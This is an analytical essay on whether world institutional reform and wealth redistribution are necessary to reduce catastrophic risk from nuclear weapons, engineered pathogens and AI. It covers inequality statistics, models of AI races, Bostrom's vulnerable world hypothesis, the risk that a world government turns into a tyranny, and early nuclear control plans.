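# Global institutional reform and wealth redistribution as responses to catastrophic technology risk

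## What is claimed and what would count as evidence

Some scholars of global risk hold that humanity cannot safely manage technologies that could kill or destabilise on a global scale unless it reforms international institutions and narrows the gap between rich and poor. Their proposals range from stronger arms treaties to a world government, and from higher taxes on billionaires to payments from rich countries to poor ones. Critics reply that such reforms have little to do with the danger, that they would come too late, or that a body strong enough to police every state would itself be dangerous.

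A 2026 preprint, *Inequality's contribution to global catastrophic risk*, contains the strongest recent statement of the redistributive half of this claim. It argues that inequality erodes trust and weakens democracies, which makes catastrophes harder to prevent, and that wealth redistribution is therefore "not only just, but also necessary to avoid the worst catastrophes". This conclusion goes further than the title, because reducing a risk doesn't always require removing everything that contributes to it. Fast driving contributes to road deaths, for example, but a country can reduce those deaths with seat belts and better junctions without lowering the speed limit. To show that redistribution is necessary, one must also show that no other measures would be enough, which is much harder than showing that inequality adds to the risk.

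### The technologies and the harms

The technologies at issue are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens (viruses or bacteria altered to spread or kill more effectively) and advanced AI (systems that could outperform people at most intellectual work). They differ in who could cause a disaster. For nuclear weapons, it is largely states. *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (Jones, 2023) describes how much of the writing on catastrophe has concentrated instead on individuals and small groups: researchers who let an altered virus escape, attackers who release one on purpose, and programmers who give a powerful AI system the wrong goals by mistake. A reform has to reach the people who could cause the disaster. A treaty binds governments, so it affects a lone attacker only if those governments then regulate laboratories.

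The harms also differ. Catastrophic effects are mass death and the collapse of societies. Destabilising effects, such as job losses, arms races and the concentration of power, need not kill anyone, though they can lead to catastrophe, as when an arms race ends in war. Redistribution might greatly help workers who lose their jobs to AI without changing the chance of an engineered pandemic, so evidence that it helps those workers is not evidence that it makes a pandemic less likely.

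Global catastrophic risk is the risk of a disaster that kills a large share of humanity. One common threshold is 10% of the world population, or about 820 million people today. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a permanent global collapse and a long-lasting global dictatorship as examples of catastrophes that researchers rank with extinction. Including dictatorship creates a difficulty for proposals for world government, since a world government that went wrong could itself be the existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp object that the dominant school defines existential risk by the loss of large amounts of value, and so builds in ethical assumptions that most people do not share, a dispute that a threshold based on deaths avoids.

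Extinction also differs in structure from other disasters. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, the welfare of society takes the form

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

where E is the expected value, c_t is consumption at time t, u is the wellbeing it yields, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A war or a pandemic pushes c_t down for some years. Extinction sets S_t to zero for good. Some arguments about inequality apply to the first case only. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge, holds that inequality slows recovery from disasters and calls this a key finding of more than a century of disaster studies. If so, a more equal world would lose less in a catastrophe that left survivors. The point has no bearing on extinction,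 from which nobody recovers.

### Safety as a public good

A global public good is a benefit that no country can be excluded from, such as the absence of a pandemic. Each country is therefore tempted to free-ride, that is, to let others pay for it. Suppose a hundred identical countries could set up a system for detecting new pathogens early, at a total cost of €10 billion, and the system would be worth €1 billion to each of them. Together they would gain €90 billion after paying for it, but a country that paid alone would lose €9 billion, so each waits for the rest. The Australian Treasury lecture states the general condition as MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that the marginal social benefit of mitigation effort M exceeds the marginal private benefit to whoever pays for it.

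The failure in this example doesn't depend on inequality, since the countries are identical and the safeguard still goes unbuilt. Free-riding is therefore an argument for institutions that get states to pay their share, but it supports redistribution only with further premises. Those premises are easier to find for a weakest-link good, whose level depends on the least capable contributor. When countries try to eradicate a disease, one country too poor to find and isolate its last cases can keep the disease circulating for everyone, which gives richer countries a selfish reason to pay for its clinics.

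### How unequal the world is

Within-country inequality means differences in income or wealth among the residents of one state, and between-country inequality means differences in average income, wealth or capability among states. Economists often summarize a distribution with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. *World Inequality Report 2026* (Gómez-Carrera, Chancel and colleagues, 2025) ranks all adults together, wherever they live, so its estimates of world shares for 2025 reflect both kinds of inequality.

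| Group of adults | Share of world income | Share of world wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest 50% | 8% | 2% |
| Middle 40% | 38% | 23% |
| Richest 10% | 53% | 75% |
| Richest 1% (part of the 10%) | 20% | 37% |

Income here includes pensions and unemployment benefits and is measured before taxes and other transfers. The richest 56,000 or so adults own about three times as much as the poorer half of humanity combined. The World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* of the same findings puts average income in North America and Oceania at about thirteen times that in Sub-Saharan Africa, adjusted for price differences.

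The 2026 preprint starts from the premise that inequality is rising, but whether it is depends on the measure. The richest 0.001% owned about 3.8% of the world's wealth in 1995 and nearly 6.1% in 2025, according to Gómez-Carrera and colleagues, but their figures also show the richest tenth's share of world income falling from 58% in 2000 to 53% in 2025. Over the same years, the poorest half's share of world consumption rose from 7% to 12%, according to Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality*. *Rising income inequality across half of global population and socioecological implications* found that inequality within countries increased for 46–59% of the world's people and decreased for 31–36% between 1990 and 2023. Much of the apparent convergence between countries is due to China and India. Without those two, the Global Development Institute in Manchester found, the Gini coefficient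 rose from about 0.55 in 1990 to over 0.62 by 2024.

A writer who links inequality to catastrophe has to say whether they mean inequality within countries or between them. They need within-country figures to support an argument about trust among citizens and between-country figures to support one about bargaining between governments.

### The range of reforms

Institutional reform is a change in the rules, powers or membership of the bodies through which states act together. The mildest version is a stronger treaty, which states may still break or leave. An inspection body adds officials with a right to enter a reactor or a laboratory and report what they find. A changed United Nations might have different voting rules, or limits on the veto of its most powerful members. The most drastic proposal is a world authority able to enforce rules against any state. This is a large step beyond inspection,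 because inspectors can announce that a great power is cheating, but only a world authority could make it stop. Other proposals involve no coercion. A committee of experts under the economist Joseph Stiglitz has called for an International Panel on Inequality, which would track inequality and advise governments.

Redistribution moves income, wealth or access to technology from richer to poorer people or countries. Much of it happens already. According to the World Inequality Lab, taxes and transfers cut income gaps by more than 30% in Europe and in North America and Oceania. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much more to do and across which borders. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues calculate that a 3% global tax on fewer than 100,000 of the richest people would raise over $750 billion a year. Aid moves money from richer to poorer countries, but net income payments in the other direction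 are currently roughly three times as large, at around 1% of world output a year. Benefit sharing would give countries that do not develop a technology a share of its income, products or know-how. Luke Kemp, a scholar of societal collapse, has proposed a cap on personal wealth.

These instruments do not all reduce the same kind of inequality. If the United States taxed its billionaires and spent the money at home, it would reduce inequality among Americans but not the gap between the United States and Niger.

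### Four positions

To state the rival positions in symbols, let p(R, M) be the probability of a global catastrophe over some period. R is 1 if the world adopts the proposed reform and 0 if it does not. M stands for all other measures against the danger, such as laboratory rules, export controls and vaccine stockpiles. Let p* be the highest probability that people would accept.

- The necessity claim: p(0, M) > p* for every feasible M. Without the reform, no set of other measures brings the risk down to an acceptable level.
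- The contribution claim: p(1, M) < p(0, M). The reform lowers the risk, whether or not other measures could do so too.
- The irrelevance view: p(1, M) ≈ p(0, M). The reform makes no real difference, perhaps because it works on the wrong causes, perhaps because it would take fifty years and the danger is ten years off.
- The harm view: p(1, M) > p(0, M). The reform makes catastrophe more likely.

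The preprint's last sentence claims that redistribution is necessary. Most writers sympathetic to its position claim less. Jones argues that policies against catastrophic risk will work better if they take global justice into account. She works through the case of climate change, where rich countries caused most of the emissions and poor countries suffer most of the damage. Nuclear weapons and pathogens do not obviously share that pattern. Schmidt and Juijn, in *Inequality and the Long Term Future*, suggest that inequality could increase existential risk, but they present this as somewhat speculative.

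On the other side, Jones notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the harm view as early as 2002, when he listed "misguided world government" as an existential risk. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk. Their doubt is also relevant to the preprint, because one of its two routes from inequality to catastrophe involves the weakening of democracies.

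A person can reasonably hold different positions on different reforms, for example that inspection bodies lower the risk, that a world authority would raise it, and that wealth taxes do neither. The model in the Australian Treasury lecture can be used as a simple check on any proposal. In it, the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability, A, and falls with defensive capacity, D, so a reform has to slow the growth of A or build up D to lower the risk. A transfer that does neither may be just, but it doesn't improve the chance of survival. A transfer of know-how in biology could well increase both A and D.

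### What evidence could settle it

The necessity claim covers every feasible set of alternatives, so one good counterexample would refute it. This would be a case in which very unequal states with weak common institutions reduced a comparable danger to a tolerable level and kept it there, though people will disagree about what counts as comparable. Supporting the claim requires ruling out the alternatives in general, which data on inequality cannot do. That requires a theoretical argument that states without a common authority, or societies with a wide gap between rich and poor, must fail. The claim also needs a value for p*, which its defenders seldom supply. If the only acceptable risk is zero, no set of measures is enough, so every reform is trivially "necessary" and the claim gives no guidance on what to do.

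Evidence for the contribution claim has to show cause and effect and give some idea of the effect's size. Support for the irrelevance view has to come from studies precise enough to rule out a worthwhile effect, since failing to find an effect is not enough. Support for the harm view requires cases in which stronger central powers, or wider access to a technology, made matters worse.

A direct test would compare catastrophes in reformed and unreformed worlds, which is impossible because there is only one world. Past disasters help only a little. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions, well under a tenth of humanity. The Black Death killed around one in three Europeans, and the European colonisation of the Americas may have reduced the indigenous population by over 80%. Those two may have reached the 10% threshold, but they didn't involve nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI systems,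 and they took place in a world without an inspectorate or a United Nations.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs would provide little evidence about whether a reform works either. The Australian Treasury lecture quotes an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that puts the risk at 1 in 6 over the coming century. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 550 a year. If a reform halved the yearly risk, the probability of fifty years without a catastrophe would be about 96%, compared with 91% without the reform. Fifty years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the reform had worked. The 1 in 6 figure is also an expert's judgement, since there is no series of past extinctions from which to calculate it.

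That leaves three kinds of indirect evidence. Researchers can compare countries, as the preprint does when it cites lower death tolls in democracies, especially those with low inequality. But many of the least unequal countries are in Europe and are also rich, and wealth pays for hospitals and flood defences however it is distributed. Researchers can also study past attempts at arms control, but there are few cases, and the states that signed were often those with the least to lose. Finally, they can run a collective-risk game, an experiment in which a group must jointly pay a fixed sum or risk losing what its members have left. Experimenters can randomly assign inequality in these groups, which they cannot do with countries, but the players risk losing only a little money and not their lives.

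Most of these substitutes test one link of a longer chain. For instance, inequality may lead to mistrust, mistrust to weak cooperation, weak cooperation to poor safeguards, and poor safeguards to a higher chance of disaster. If each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would have a 24% chance of holding. A second, separate route from inequality to disaster would raise the probability that at least one route holds, so it matters how many routes there are and whether they are separate.

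## Why rival states may fail to control a dangerous technology, and whether a world authority would

The usual argument that states without a common authority will fail to control a dangerous technology, even if they all want to avoid disaster, starts with competition. When several states or companies pursue the same technology, each can gain by taking slightly less care than the others, and they may all end up taking far less care than any would have taken alone.

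### How a race wears down safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model such a race mathematically. They had AI developers in mind, but they note that the model also fits other technologies where the first to succeed gains a large advantage. Each of n competing teams has a capability c, set at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the technology first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of how safe the losing teams were.

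A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a score that skill can raise by up to 10. If µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats a completely safe one whatever their skills.

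Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. The teams are then all in the same position, so they choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than losing, because its own win brings s on average and a rival's win brings s(1 − e). The cut therefore gains it ε·s·e/µ. It also costs something, because the team might have won anyway and now runs a higher risk of disaster if it does. That cost is ε/n. Teams go on cutting until the gain equals the cost:

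s·e/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(e·n)

If µ is at least e·n, everyone chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(e·n). Extra rivals increase the risk because the expected loss from carelessness, ε/n, shrinks as the number of rivals, n, grows, while the gain doesn't depend on n.

The risks teams take depend on what they know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(e·n − e + 1), capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it needs to go only fast enough to discourage the runner-up. Its safety level is Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The table applies these formulas with µ = 2.

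| Enmity | Teams | Disaster if no capability is known | Disaster if each knows its own | Disaster if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row of the table where the danger is above zero. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, extra teams make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took risks. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the probability of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

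Inspectors who only published each state's progress could make a race more dangerous. Inspection helps if states use it to enforce an agreement to slow down, a possibility the basic model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust such an agreement needs.

In this model, transferring technology from the leading state to its closest rival would reduce inequality between countries but raise the risk of disaster, unless the transfer also made the two states less hostile. By the formula Δ/e, a leader at full enmity takes every precaution with a lead of 1 but accepts an 80% chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2. Transfers to countries outside the race would not affect the modelled risk.

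The model contains no data, so it can show that a race might thwart well-meaning competitors but not how often this happens. It also simplifies by assuming that every team builds the technology, nobody can make a binding promise, no regulator exists, and all the teams understand the risk equally well.

### Whether states have to race

Governments can also decide not to race. Whether they will depends on what they think they would gain. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025) sets out the payoffs, as advocates of racing see them, for two rivals who could race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work. If neither races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better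 by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. A world authority could solve it by punishing whoever raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong because racing raises the chance of losing control of AI systems and gives rivals a motive for preventive war, both of which would hurt the winner too. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that these dangers cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 2 and the value of racing together from 2 to 1. A country now does best to hold back if its rival does, for 3 instead of 2, but still does best to race if its rival races, for 1 instead of 0. The two sides then need to reassure each other that they will hold back, and inspections might be enough.

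The disagreement depends largely on whether the first AGI would give its developers a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead to take control of everyone else. People who expect such an advantage have a reason to race even at considerable risk. Some of them add that safety researchers learn most from the most advanced systems, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

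Rival states will find it harder to reassure each other about AI than about missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both could enter a war expecting to win. They might also fear that AI would let an enemy find and destroy their missile submarines. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would prevent this, but a government that wrongly feared a first strike might still shoot first. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and they urge the United States not to provoke it. If they are right, the two countries could still avoid this race without any new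 authority over them.

### Risk from many independent holders

A technology can also become more dangerous because more people have it, even if none of them are rivals. If ten actors hold a weapon and each independently has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster with it, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Over ten years, it is about 63%.

Having fewer holders or making each holder safer would lower this number. Cutting the holders from ten to five would reduce the yearly risk to 4.9%, and making each of the ten holders ten times safer would reduce it to 1%. A world authority could cut the number of holders by taking the weapon away from everyone else. Better locks, training and command systems make each holder safer, and states can adopt them without giving up any sovereignty.

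The second method works for nuclear weapons because so few states have them. It looks much less promising for a technology that a million people could use, since each of them would have to be extremely unlikely to cause a disaster. Even if each had only a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing one, the yearly risk of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

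Bostrom makes the best-known argument about such technologies in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back once drawn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists could have tried to keep the discovery secret, but others would have rediscovered it. Governments could have closed physics departments or confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden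 a supply. He concludes that many cities would have burned, and that only luck made the real bomb difficult to build.

The hypothesis itself is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
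- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He describes four ways a technology could cause it.

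- Mass destruction becomes easy, as with the glass-and-metal bomb (type 1). How easy it has to be depends on how much damage one attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years.
- Powerful states have a strong reason to use a destructive capability (type 2a). During the Cold War, submarines that could survive an attack and retaliate made it pointless to strike first. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason to attack before the other did.
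- Very many people each do a little damage, and it adds up (type 2b). Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C.
- A technology contains a hidden danger, so that even well-coordinated people with good intentions use it and destroy themselves (type 0). In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium.

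### Four possible remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world, and thinks that the first two would give only limited protection.

The first option is to restrict technology. Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible, and the permanent stagnation that followed would itself count as an existential catastrophe. But governments and funders can be selective, discouraging cheaper ways of enriching uranium and speeding up protective work such as monitoring disease outbreaks. This gains time, though it would not remove a danger that has no good defence.

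A second approach is to change people's motives. If a single attacker could end civilisation, the number of would-be attackers would have to fall to zero. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people, a hundred million or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers is a change of about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the possibilities span five powers of ten, it helps in only about 6% of cases. Some people hope that redistribution would reduce the number of terrorists by reducing poverty. The evidence has yet to establish that poverty creates terrorists, and even if it did, removing half of them would do little against this kind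 of technology.

Changed motives would help much more with the first-strike problem, where only a few governments matter. Two nuclear powers that trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little reason to attack, however great the advantage of striking first.

Bostrom's third remedy is preventive policing thorough enough to catch anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. But better policing within countries does not stop governments from attacking each other, and might make them more capable of it. The bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting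 their citizens.

The fourth remedy is global governance strong enough to settle the most serious disputes between states. A global institution could order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, or it could keep its own arsenal in case someone cheated. Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, and a global institution would have to compel it to monitor them.

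Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise the world would require both stronger preventive policing and stronger global governance. This holds only if there is some discoverable technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. He treats that as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that no such technology exists. He also declines to judge whether the reforms would be good overall. He mentions redistribution only as a possible side effect, remarking that global governance might lead to larger transfers to the world's poor.

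He does argue against waiting until a black ball appears. States could take decades to negotiate an effective institution and years to build a surveillance system, but a blogger might explain a new method of mass destruction within days of its discovery. The Cold War superpowers knew about the nuclear danger for decades but achieved only limited disarmament.

### Objections to the hypothesis

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a rough opposite to that hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that any set of capabilities is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance remain as weak as they are now. He sees a range of positions between the two and takes the Vulnerable World Hypothesis seriously, so he clarifies the dispute more than he refutes the hypothesis.

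His point that a technology's danger depends on the state of the world as well as on the laws of physics does weaken the urn analogy. A virus that would cause a pandemic in one population might fail in another whose immune systems could make antibodies to it, so the colour of a ball can change. Optimists about technology conclude that faster progress might be safer, because it would bring vaccines, protective equipment and other antidotes sooner. They add that a global regulator would mistakenly hold back some antidotes along with the dangers, and that the people most likely to obey a ban are those with peaceful uses in mind.

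These objections are stronger for some dangers than for others. A vaccine is a plausible antidote to a virus, but decades of research have not produced a dependable defence against a large nuclear attack. Faster research helps if the antidote comes before the weapon or soon after it. It hurts if it brings the weapon forward by years but not the antidote, and nobody knows which outcome is more common.

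Nielsen also raises the possibility of a tax on dangerous AI, which would not need a world authority. Safety is largely a public good, so markets provide too little of it, and the standard answer in economics is to tax whatever causes the harm, as a carbon tax does. The AI tax would change companies' incentives, but it would not restrain a government that wanted a weapon or an individual who wanted to kill.

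### World government after 1945, and two alternatives

The argument for a world authority is much older than the urn metaphor. After the atomic bombings of 1945, the physicist Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell both called for a form of world government. The reasoning behind such calls is roughly that independent states sooner or later go to war, and a state that is losing will break any promise not to build or use its most powerful weapons. On this view, nuclear war would be intolerable, so states must hand their nuclear weapons to a power above them. Most of the scientists who built the bomb favoured some version of international control, such as the Baruch Plan.

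More than eighty years have passed without a nuclear war between great powers, although no world government exists. Whether this refutes the first step's claim of necessity depends on how lucky those years were. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also notes that prominent security scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability of war was always very low. Deterrence between independent states is a reasonable counterexample to that claim if Waltz and Mueller are right, but not if the near-miss estimate is right, because deterrence would then have been too likely to fail to be an acceptable method.

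There are also alternatives to both independent states and a single world state. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has proposed dispersing sovereignty above and below the state. People would belong to political units of several sizes, from the neighbourhood to the world, and none would have the final say on everything. A global body might make decisions about weapons, countries about schools, and towns about policing. A would-be tyrant would have to capture several levels of government instead of one. Enforcement would be difficult because a great power that kept its army could ignore the global body, while a global body with enough force to overrule a great power may also have enough to take over the other levels.

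The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues for mutual restraint without a world state. States would agree to give up certain capabilities instead of obeying a superior. For example, two nuclear powers might store their warheads away from their missiles and let each other's officials check. Neither could then launch a surprise attack, and each would have some warning if the other began reassembling its weapons. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduces the gain from defecting, so there is less need to punish it.

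Mutual restraint is best suited to weapons that are large and few, and to dangers that come from governments. It would be harder to apply to AI systems, which are difficult to count, and on its own it would do nothing about an individual with a pathogen. States could agree to regulate their laboratories and inspect each other's regulators, but that would be more like an ordinary treaty, which some countries might never join.

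### The danger of tyranny

The main objection to a world authority is that it could become a tyranny that nobody could escape or overthrow. Immanuel Kant made an early version of it in the eighteenth century, when he rejected a universal monarchy in favour of a league of independent states. He thought that laws lose force as the territory under them grows, so a world state would become a despotism and eventually collapse into anarchy. His prediction is milder than the modern one in at least one respect, because he did not expect the despotism to last.

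The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds two problems that would arise even under a democratic world government. People harmed by its policies could not escape them by moving elsewhere. Voters already know little about what their national governments do, and they would know even less about what a world government does. Bostrom himself warns that the whole world would share a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured the government, no other country would be left to show that a different system worked better.

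Writing on Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge during the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He argues that one way this could happen is if exaggerated fears of doomsday were used to justify a world government that then turned totalitarian. He thinks that people underrate inaction, and that countries that did little about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich, while some that waged "total war" on it starved.

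History gives some reason to doubt that such a regime would last. In *What the Future Holds*, on Bet On It, Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping relaxed controls after Mao's death. Even so, *Stable totalitarianism* estimates that the worst crimes of such regimes killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, and perhaps over 100 million.

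These cases may be a poor guide to a world state. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime, but a world state would have no foreign enemies. Technology could also remove some of the weaknesses of earlier regimes. In another Econlib post, Caplan suggests that a totalitarian government might use genetic tests to identify people inclined to oppose it. A system like the High-tech Panopticon would help it more obviously.

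### How much risk of tyranny would be too much

Suppose the probability of an existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year, and a world authority would halve it to 0.05%. Over a century, the risk would fall from 9.5% (1 − 0.999^100) to 4.9% (1 − 0.9995^100), a reduction of about 4.6 percentage points. If a permanent tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, an authority that raised the risk of such a tyranny by more than about 4.6 points would do more harm than good.

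The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. The second row of the table starts from Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the coming century.

| Assumption | Catastrophe risk without authority | Catastrophe risk with authority | Break-even added risk of tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, halved, over a century | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.6 points |
| 1 in 6 per century, yearly risk halved | 16.7% | 8.7% | 8.0 points |
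| 0.1% a year, cut by a tenth, over a century | 9.5% | 8.6% | 0.9 points |
| 0.1% a year, halved, over a thousand years | 63.2% | 39.4% | about 24 points |

The last row favours a world authority only if the danger of tyranny is concentrated in the early years, because an authority with a steady risk of turning tyrannical would also have a thousand years in which to do so. Judgements about how bad each outcome is matter just as much. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be half as bad as extinction should double every figure in the last column.

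Caplan's 5% cannot be used directly in this calculation, which needs the probability of tyranny if states create an authority minus the probability if they don't. His figure is an overall probability, given everything he knew, and so already reflects the chance that no world government will ever exist. Spread evenly over the thousand years, it comes to about 0.5% per century, well under 4.6 points. But suppose someone accepted his 5% and thought there was a one in five chance of any world government, totalitarian or not, emerging in those thousand years. They would have to believe that about a quarter of possible world governments turn totalitarian and last, which is far above 4.6 points. Conquerors would create some of those governments, however, and the danger might be much smaller for an authority that states had created by agreement.

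Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers. States have never formed a world authority, so there are no past cases to help estimate how often one goes wrong. The calculation still rules out the views that a world authority is worth having however great the risk, and that any risk of tyranny is enough to reject one.

### Whether limits could make an authority safe

Defenders of a world authority can reply that the danger depends on its design, and that its mandate could be limited. Bostrom points out that his argument supports only the power to deal with problems that could devastate civilisation, such as wars between great powers and races to build weapons of mass destruction. The authority would need no say over trade, schools or religion. This reply works well for nuclear weapons, since inspectors can check enrichment plants without watching ordinary people, but less well for a pathogen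 that anyone could make at home. An authority limited to preventing people from making such a pathogen might still have to watch every home.

Bostrom's argument doesn't require the authority to be legitimate. To protect a vulnerable world, he says, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose safety on everyone else in an emergency. Many people who would accept a body with a narrow mandate and equal rights for its members would reject this arrangement.

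Dividing the authority's powers is another safeguard. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only with the permission of several independent parties and shows each official only what they need to see. Suppose three parties must all agree before anyone can use it, and each has a 10% chance of falling under a tyrant's control. If these chances are independent, the tyrant has only a 0.1% chance of controlling all three. But requiring all three to agree also makes the system less dependable in an emergency. If each party has a 5% chance of failing to act in time, the system fails about 14% of the time. The chances may also not be independent, since a tyrant who controlled appointments could capture all three parties at once.

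A right to leave the world authority would answer the objection that there is no escape from it, but would conflict with the authority's purpose, because a government that wanted to build a forbidden weapon could leave first. A compromise would permanently bind all states to the authority's rules on the dangerous technology and leave them independent in everything else. People could still move from a badly governed country to a better one, but they couldn't escape the authority's rules.

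Another reply is that catastrophe can also lead to tyranny. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A surveillance system designed carefully in calm times might therefore be less dangerous than one that frightened governments built in a hurry. The earlier calculation can include this by assuming that one catastrophe in five would leave survivors under a permanent tyranny, and counting that tyranny as a second loss of equal size. An authority that prevents 4.6 points of catastrophe then also prevents 0.9 points of tyranny, which raises the break-even point to about 5.6.

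Caplan's argument against a world authority is that fear of doomsday can produce a tyranny even if the catastrophe never comes. A campaign for such an authority would have to persuade people that the danger was extreme, and that belief might make them willing to accept an authority without the limits meant to make it safe.

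## What attempts at international control have achieved

In 1946 the United States offered to hand its nuclear weapons to an international authority if other countries accepted certain conditions. No government has since made a comparable offer about a dangerous technology, so the episode is the best evidence on whether rival states will accept that much control. Later treaties were weaker, but most countries joined them. Their record shows how far inspection and enforcement can go without a world authority.

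### The plan of 1946

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea of international control of the atomic bomb back to the Second World War. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, proposed introducing control in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then admit UN inspectors, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Secretary of State James Byrnes had taken a harder line, but he accepted a version of Bush's plan after finding that the bomb didn't help him bargain with the Soviets.

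A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal then asked a group of experts, including Robert Oppenheimer, for a detailed plan for international control, which they finished in March 1946. The experts thought inspection alone would fail because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. An inspector who found one would still have to guess what its owner intended.

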